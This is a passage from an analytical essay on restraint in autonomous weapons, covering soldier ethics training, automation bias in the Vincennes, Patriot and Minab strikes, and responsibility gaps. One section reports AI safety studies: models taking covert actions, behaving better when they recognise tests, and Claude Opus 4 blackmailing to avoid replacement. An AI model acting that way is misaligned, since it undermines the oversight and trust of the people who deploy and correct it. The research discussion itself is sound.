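The ICRC has come to a similar view. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 report for the organisation by Terry and McQuinn, describes a week-long exercise in which the Australian Army deprived officer cadets of sleep and food. Instructors then tried to involve them in simulated unlawful acts, and many cadets went along. They were shocked when they later heard recordings of what they had done, and said the experience had taught them more than anything else about the need for firm moral principles before combat. The cadets' college has since made training under such conditions part of its ethics programme.

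The cadets' failure is good evidence that people can fail to apply what they learned in class when they are tired. It is weaker evidence of what the cadets would have done in war, because they knew they were on an exercise and may have assumed the instructors would not let anyone be harmed.

A 2004 ICRC study recommended teaching the laws of war as orders backed by discipline and warned against appealing to moral values, which it considered unreliable. Terry and McQuinn disagree. They distinguish between soldiers who obey a rule to avoid punishment, those who obey it to fit in with their unit, and those who have made it part of who they are. They think the law has more lasting influence when soldiers also accept the values behind it. This makes sense for small units far from any commander, where soldiers who fear only punishment have little reason to hold back. *This is who we are* (Trew,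 2025) takes up the same idea and examines how military ethics, culture and religion can help spread the law.

The 2018 report drew on surveys and interviews with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area. Officers' support for the attack fell most when they learned both that a legal officer considered it unlawful and that most of their unit considered it unethical. Comrades can also weaken restraint, for example by protecting one another from investigation. A soldier may therefore behave well in one unit and badly in another, even with the same training.

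The intensity of training also appears to matter. The ICRC researcher Andrew Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 trainee US Army officers at the beginning or end of their courses and asked whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees were ambivalent or put their unit first. Those on a three-month course or a part-time university programme changed little, but cadets at the end of four years at the US Military Academy gave priority to civilians. Civilian students showed no such change during university.

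Bell also asked combat veterans about their leaders. Graduates of the academy enforced the laws of war more often than other officers, although they were no stricter about other rules. Units also protected civilians more when their leaders stressed that doing so was right. The same veterans judged both the leader and the unit, so a veteran who admired his lieutenant may have described the unit too generously.

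These findings give Arkin's approach some support. Four years of education apparently persuaded cadets to accept more danger for the sake of civilians, whereas an engineer could give a robot that priority from the start. But the cadets were also weighing the safety of their comrades, and a robot that protects people would likewise have to weigh their safety against that of civilians.

### Machines whose restraint is learned

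Fatigue and grief do not affect a behaviour of the kind Arkin proposed. If its rule forbids firing at a person with raised hands, that rule stays the same throughout a war. Pressure can still affect the robot through damaged sensors, deception or a flood of conflicting reports, but it does not change the rule.

A neural network that has learned restraint from examples and rewards contains no such readable rule. As with a soldier, engineers have to infer its restraint from its behavior, and it may later face situations unlike those in which they observed it. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. They are not weapons, but their developers also try to train restraint into them and need to know whether it lasts.

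*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method similar to Martins's training model. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to recall a short set of principles and reason from them before acting. The most important principle forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from the training. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

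That is a larger improvement than any in the brigade in Iraq, and it shows that trained restraint can carry over to new situations. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made them take covert actions less often. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it isn't being tested.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the scenario was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. Still, the result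 fits Chupilkin's finding that one sentence about a test made models much less willing to start a war, although both studies used models that are now old.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is not real. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about tests in which its models affected real outside systems. The models' instructions described the test environment as simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

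The models' false instructions partly excuse their behavior. But a weapon may also receive false information about its situation, and one trained mostly in simulators will have destroyed thousands of simulated targets without hurting anyone. If it treats signs of real people as flaws in the simulation, it may attack when it should hold fire. Testers would miss this problem if they disguised every test as a real mission. To find it, they would also have to label some tests as exercises and then add evidence that the people in them were real.

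Arkin's method has an advantage here because his formula for a behaviour has no separate input for whether the situation is an exercise. Unless an engineer adds one, misclassifying a battle as an exercise cannot relax the behaviour's rule. To aim for the same result, designers could train learning machines to treat every target as real, as soldiers learn to treat every rifle as loaded. They would then have to test whether the training had carried over to combat.

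### How to tell whether restraint persists

An average failure rate can hide the failures that matter. Suppose that a machine makes an unlawful attack in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary decisions but in 1 of every 50 under pressure, and that 5 per cent of its decisions are made under pressure. Its overall failure rate is

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. That looks only slightly worse than its performance in calm conditions, but just over half of its unlawful attacks come from the 5 per cent of decisions made under pressure. Testers should therefore run many trials under pressure and report them separately. In 1,000 such trials, this machine would make about 20 unlawful attacks, compared with one in 1,000 calm trials.

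Machines are easier to test than soldiers because engineers can repeat the same situation and change one thing at a time. They could cut the communications link, shorten the time to decide, have an operator demand an attack, or add evidence that an apparent exercise is real. Restraint has held if the machine refuses unlawful attacks about as reliably after each change as before it. Testers should invent some of the pressures after training has finished, so that the machine cannot have been trained on them, and repeat the trials whenever engineers retrain the machine. They should also include incoming attacks that the machine ought to stop, because a weapon that hesitated as the sentries did in Beirut would pass a test that counted only wrongful shots.

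To test this in soldiers, an army could randomly choose which companies receive ethics training first and use the others as a control group until they are trained. Researchers could check the soldiers' answers against civilian complaints and vehicle recordings. They could follow the companies for a year or more, including periods after a unit had suffered casualties or changed its leader. If the trained companies still behaved better in those periods, that would be strong evidence that the soldiers had absorbed the restraint and were not just responding to a leader's attention.

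Trials can only show how often a learning machine fails to show restraint under the pressures that testers thought to include, so no number of trials can prove that it will show restraint in every situation.

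## Whether human supervisors catch a weapon's errors

Trials cannot cover every situation, so supporters of human supervision want a person to catch the remaining errors. That person can fail by letting a wrongful attack go ahead or by making a mistake the machine would not have made. Laboratory studies and military accidents provide examples of both.

### Trust, attention and time

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

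Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges, and some had a computer aid that pointed out problems. The students knew the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, most students followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

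Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed about 16 per cent of these double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Performance declined much less when people alternated half-hours of watching and rest.

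Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Suppose a weapon's supervisor had the same miss rates. If 500 of the weapon's 1,000 proposed attacks were wrongful, the supervisor would stop 465 and miss 35. If engineers improved the weapon until only ten were wrongful, the supervisor would stop seven and miss three. Civilians would be much safer, mostly because the weapon proposed fewer wrongful attacks, even though the supervisor caught a smaller share of them.

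Checking is even harder when the operator has only seconds to decide. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in about 29 seconds. If an interceptor must launch ten seconds before impact, the operator has at most 19 seconds to notice the alert, check it and decide. That leaves little time to ask another unit what it can see, so the operator may have only the machine's classification to rely on.

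### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

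The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and the crew then interpreted later information to fit the idea that a fighter was attacking. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

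This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the crew acted against accurate data from the machine. The displays contributed to the error. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The case supports Arkin's view that people under stress can ignore evidence that software would use, but it does not show that a fully automatic Aegis would not have shot down the airliner. The system measured the aircraft's altitude correctly but did not identify it as civilian, and a rule against firing at climbing aircraft would also prevent firing at some real attackers.

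Captain David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides also had the aircraft on radar and correctly concluded that it was not a threat, but he did not stop the Vincennes from firing. The aircraft was climbing, and his ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. Carlson was not fighting gunboats at the time, which may have made it easier to think clearly.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were the target and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

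The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats they would face in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had also not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their track with the wider picture of the airspace.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied, apparently without intending to fire yet. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers started the attack. The people involved had the authority to stop the weapon but misunderstood what it was about to do.

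The number of friendly aircraft made even a very low error rate dangerous. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a system tracked every sortie once and mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile alerts would be false. The board found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

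John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, examined the shootdowns for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed designers for automating tasks without working out what operators would have left to do, and the Army for coming to trust the system uncritically even though tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Rehearsing a fixed sequence of button presses could make crews quick but would not teach them when to doubt the display.

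Hawley's analysis is a stronger argument against supervision in name only than against supervision in general. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita contrast the Army's reliance on the Patriot's automation with the Navy's approach to Aegis, which gives the crew a larger role in deciding how much to automate. This suggests that an armed force can influence automation bias through its doctrine and training. But the Vincennes was also a Navy ship with Aegis, so giving the crew a larger role does not rule out errors.

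### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and early reports put the total at 175 or more.

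The US military planned its attacks on Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people decide which targets to attack. Minab is therefore evidence about how well people review targets with a machine's help, not about how well they supervise a weapon that selects its own targets.

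The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites the Los Angeles Times as reporting that the analyst recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, and the imagery was seven years old.

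*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old satellite images with newer ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. But they had little reason to ask because they had only outdated information. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison or carried out the optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

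Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list and say that AI would probably not have made the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg's sources, as reported by EconoTimes, describe a larger role for Maven. They say that it recommended the site as a target while military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

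These accounts are compatible. People left a false record in the database, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and the reviewers did not check it against newer evidence. Automation bias could explain why they didn't, but so could ordinary trust in an official list. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which US forces misidentified their targets and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Drone crews had followed the targeted car for about eight hours beforehand, so such mistakes can happen without time pressure or a machine's recommendation.

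Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denied responsibility in an interview on 11 October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role it had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

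The Pentagon could clarify much of this. Its inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Outlook India reports that investigators found outdated intelligence, stale imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by 26 November. Until it does, any account of automation bias's role at Minab depends on anonymous sources.

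A shortage of time may matter less than the pace of the campaign suggests. Giving each of 1,000 targets a 30-minute review takes 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The military chose when the war would start, so it could have arranged those reviews beforehand. But 30 more minutes with the same outdated image would not have revealed the school. A built-in check against a list of protected sites would also have failed if the list came from the same records. Either software or a person might have caught the error by comparing each target with current public maps.

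### Experiments with military advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how well tested they said the adviser was.

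People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore worsen a reviewer's judgement by replacing suspicion with unearned confidence. However, the participants were members of the public and their mistakes could not kill anyone, so trained operators might behave differently.

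In another experiment from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one of the images and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

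The participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's advice, as designers often recommend, but this did not protect them from being misled. The images were gone by the time the robot spoke, so they could not check who was right, and it was reasonable to defer to an adviser that seemed competent. An operator who can look again, or ask for another image, has a better chance of resisting bad advice.

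Whether a person improves on the machine also depends on which is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved anything like targeting.

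Human analysts seem to have identified objects more accurately than Maven. They were correct 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, according to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier cited by Air Force Times. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures favour human review, but they are old, and they measure how well analysts identify objects on their own. A tired analyst who approves many of Maven's suggestions in a day may do much worse than 84 per cent.

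### When people do stop an error

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

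Petrov had a second source of evidence and knew things that the warning software did not use. He was also free to report a doubt. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had fewer ways to check the alert, and they believed they might die if they waited.

Several experiments have reduced automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer make mistakes in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. The finding agrees with Hawley's advice to train Patriot crews on the system's weaknesses.

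Giving supervisors fewer other tasks also helps. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while a computer monitored its engines for faults. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people noticed only 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 per cent when its reliability varied. The problem disappeared when they had nothing to do except monitor the engines. An operator who supervises one weapon may therefore catch errors that the same operator would miss while supervising ten.

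Changes to the interface have had mixed results. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by making them wait for its answer, than when it only explained its advice. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so staff in a busy headquarters might be tempted to switch them off. Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti warn in a 2025 review that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users.

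The US Navy responded to the Vincennes disaster with a research programme on decisions under stress. Its researchers built a display that showed the evidence for and against each explanation of an aircraft's behaviour. In simulations, crews who used it identified more of the important contacts early and had to talk less to clarify the situation. They also took more defensive action against real threats, so the added caution did not simply make them slower to fire.

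### Comparing supervisors with built-in limits

A supervisor, like a governor, adds little protection against errors from a source that the weapon also relies on. If half of a weapon's wrongful attacks result from errors in a database that the supervisor also uses, even a careful supervisor is likely to let those attacks go ahead. The supervisor needs independent information to catch them.

Independent information helps only if a supervisor has time to consult it and is willing to refuse the attack. On the evidence so far, supervision is most likely to help with planned attacks on fixed targets, where reviewers can obtain a fresh image and postpone the strike. Minab was an attack of this kind, which shows that supervision helps only if reviewers use that opportunity. Supervision is least likely to help against fast incoming missiles, when the operator sees only what the weapon's sensors detect.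 In those cases, limits on where and when the weapon may fire automatically probably protect allied aircraft better than a veto does.

Nobody has published a trial that compares human supervisors with constrained behaviours or an ethical governor on the same missions. Arkin's simulations had no human comparison, and the experiments on automation bias did not test a governor. Combat records cannot currently provide this comparison either. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

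Researchers could test these arrangements in a simulator by planting wrongful targets among lawful ones, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners. They would give the same targets to a governor alone, to trained operators reviewing an unrestrained weapon, and to operators and a governor together. Some planted errors should come from the sensors and others from outdated records, and decision times should range from ten seconds to an hour. With 300 planted errors in each condition, researchers could measure a catch rate of around 80 per cent to within about five percentage points. They would also need to count the lawful attacks each arrangement blocked, including shots at incoming missiles.

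## Who answers for an unlawful killing

However an army divides restraint between software and people, some of its attacks will kill people the law protects. Somebody then has to explain what went wrong, decide whether anyone deserves blame, and compensate the families. A state can do one of these without the others. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy investigated and explained the error in detail but did not court-martial any of the crew. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

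Most of the philosophical dispute is about blame. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

### Matthias on learning machines

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" several years before he criticised Arkin's governor. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.

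With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who had control, because an operator who reads it can predict what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, since no user could have expected that.

Machines that keep learning after delivery do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so the collision is not an ordinary defect. Supervision often cannot help, because many machines work too fast for a person to follow or have information the person lacks. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such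 machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct explicit rules, so Arkin's constraints lie mostly outside the responsibility gap. A recognition network whose training ends before deployment is an intermediate case, because nobody can read its rules but its makers can test it and tell users how often it fails.

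Matthias doubts that such statistics help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people often answer for risks without knowing how they will turn out. A driver who knows that his brakes fail once in every 200 stops cannot excuse a crash by saying he could not predict when they would fail. The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It contains harms from risks that nobody knew about or was careless in overlooking, and ordinary machines cause some of those harms too.

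### Sparrow on weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try if an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his example, nothing has malfunctioned. The machine identified the soldiers correctly and had a reason for killing them, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He considers each possible defendant in turn:

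- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the military about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk, as an officer who fires artillery accepts that shells may miss. But a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine's own choices determine who dies, the less fair it is to punish the officer.
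- **The machine** is a suitable defendant only if punishment can make it suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, and an army that sent it to war would be risking a soldier's life after all.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that deploying the weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill, because nobody will answer for their deaths, or to the officer who is blamed for them.

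Sparrow's argument depends on the premise that a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He defends this partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why. He also thinks that armies would fight with less restraint if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons whose use typically leaves nobody responsible. He regards the autonomous weapons of 2007 as comparable to artillery, so his argument does not cover a ship's missile-defence gun, or probably the kind of robot Arkin proposed, which follows fixed rules.

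Sparrow expects that requiring a human to approve each attack will avoid the problem only for a while, because combat is getting faster and enemies can attack communications links. A pilot who approves an attack also relies on the software's information about the target.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that genuinely makes decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Child soldiers are a counterexample, since they seem to make decisions for which it would be wrong to punish them fully. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, denies that current designs make independent decisions, because a weapon stays within limits that people set, however complex its learning. Those people therefore remain responsible. Bellaby considers this a reason against using such weapons, because people,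 including officers, would unfairly take the blame for attacks they could neither control nor reasonably predict.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that armies already share responsibility through the chain of command. This is a good answer when the officer who chose the area, the general who approved the weapon and the minister who rushed it into service each made an identifiable mistake. It is less helpful when ten people each made a small, understandable mistake, because each of them then deserves little blame, while the death seems to warrant a great deal.

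Sparrow's premise also counts against replacing soldiers who unlawfully kill 50 people with weapons that unlawfully kill five, if the soldiers can be blamed and nobody can be blamed for what the weapons do. The replacement would widen the responsibility gap, but 45 more people would be alive, and their survival surely matters more than having somebody to punish. The gap is a good reason to keep records and compensate victims, but a weaker reason to reject a weapon that really does kill fewer people unlawfully.

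### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's answer to Sparrow is to make people accept responsibility explicitly before the weapon leaves. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a partly built program for this purpose, the responsibility advisor. In the prototype, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, which a server checks.
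2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The program also offers a rehearsal in simulation.
3. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain language, together with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept them one at a time.
4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
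5. The operator types his or her name to accept final responsibility. The program then passes the constraints to the governor.

The design also makes the people who write the constraints responsible for their part, whether they draft a rule of engagement or translate it into a form the machine can use. Arkin and colleagues point out that badly written rules of engagement have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and violations of the law.

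One operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading any explanation. Permitting an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who send separate coded authorisations. The operator must first read why each constraint forbids the attack and tick off each one. The system then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues no longer count the robot as autonomous after an override. They treat it as an extension of the people who gave the order, and say those people must accept full responsibility.

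They justify such overrides by citing the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders could be justified in breaking the laws of war in the face of imminent catastrophe. But they add that it may be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that humans could intervene only to stop the weapon from firing. Leaving it out would be better, because an army that faced a real catastrophe could still use its other weapons, whereas a built-in override would be available on every ordinary mission too.

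The published logic for overrides also contains a trap. It calculates the final permission to fire as

final permission = governor's permission ⊕ override

where ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two values is true. Suppose that the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the weapon. Both values are true, so the weapon cannot fire. A moment later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its own permission. Now only the override is true, so the formula lets the weapon fire. The requirement for two people ought to prevent this, but it would be safer to have one command that can only stop the weapon and a separate one that can permit an attack.

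The team tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One mission was based on a gathering of Taliban fighters at a cemetery, which US forces declined to bomb in 2006, and the other on footage of a helicopter crew killing a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both. The team left it to later experiments to test whether the advisor makes real operators more likely to obey the law.

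### Whether ticking a box amounts to control

Accepting each obligation gives an operator control over one decision, whether to send the weapon on this mission under these rules. That control is worth having because an officer who reads "attack every vehicle at the crossing" can refuse to go ahead, and a record of the refusal or acceptance is useful evidence later.

Even this limited control requires that the operator have enough time to read the rules and be free to refuse. Reading forty constraints at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. An operator who clicks through them at five seconds each finishes in a little over three minutes, and the record of acceptance looks the same unless it includes the times. If a superior has already approved the mission and punishes anyone who delays it, the operator's tick shows little more than obedience.

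An army could test whether operators are exercising control by occasionally inserting an unlawful obligation into a training mission. If nearly all of them notice and refuse it, their acceptance of other obligations is evidence that they understood what they were accepting. If most of them accept it, the advisor is collecting signatures from operators who don't understand what they are signing.

The operator cannot control what the weapon will recognise, however carefully they read before signing. The advisor explains how the system determines that a target is a combatant, but the operator also needs to know how often it gets this wrong where the army is sending it. A signature cannot make someone guilty of an error they had no means of foreseeing. It can settle other matters in advance, such as who must report an incident and whose unit pays for the damage, much as a loan guarantor agrees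 to pay without having done anything wrong.

### One strike under three designs

Suppose a major activates an autonomous aircraft over a farming district for four hours, to attack rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The aircraft destroys a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes and kills five farm workers. Its software had classified the pipes as launch tubes with a certainty of 0.96, above its threshold of 0.95. In trials, the software had made the same mistake with three of 40 lorries carrying pipes. The testers reported this, but an editor at the manufacturer left it out of the manual.

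If the aircraft relies only on built-in restraint, no behaviour broke its rules and nobody reviewed the attack, so investigators have to trace it to people who acted weeks or years earlier. They might question the designer who chose the threshold, the testers, the editor and the major, who sent the aircraft to a place full of pipes. The editor is the most obvious person to blame, but finding that out requires the company's internal documents, which the families are unlikely to obtain. Unless engineers have fitted a recorder, investigators may not even learn that the software mistook the pipes for launch tubes.

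With a governor, the log records how certain the system was of its target, which obligation called for force, and that no prohibition applied. Investigators can quickly tell that the rules worked as intended and that the fault lay in recognition. The log also leads them to the captain who wrote "rocket launchers must be engaged" and the engineer who translated this into a formula. Knowing who wrote a constraint helps when the constraint is wrong, but here it could direct attention to two people who did their jobs properly.

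Recording who signed for each constraint does not identify who is responsible when a constraint is missing. An army could address this by making one officer responsible for the completeness of each mission's list of prohibitions, including the map of protected sites.

If a person supervises the weapon, the log also contains the name of a sergeant who did not veto the attack. She was watching six aircraft and had eight seconds to examine a blurred thermal image of a lorry carrying tubes. She is the easiest person to blame because she was the last who could have stopped the attack. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this position. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

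Elish illustrates this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from a related gauge that there was too much water. Managers had also put up with faulty filters for weeks. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

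Another of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and a driver with nothing to do for hours is likely to stop paying attention.

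A supervisor can deserve blame too. If the sergeant had been watching one aircraft, with 20 minutes to decide and a second camera that showed men unloading pipes, allowing the attack would have been a serious failure. Investigators should therefore find out what she could see, how long she had, what else she was doing and whether she could have refused without being punished. They should also keep investigating after they identify her, because the editor's omission contributed to the deaths under all three designs.

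### Criminal intent and command responsibility

A mistake alone is generally not a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must usually prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence was not. The major in the example believed that the aircraft would attack rocket launchers, so he did not intend to kill farm workers. He might have been reckless if he had known about the failed trials and sent the aircraft anyway.

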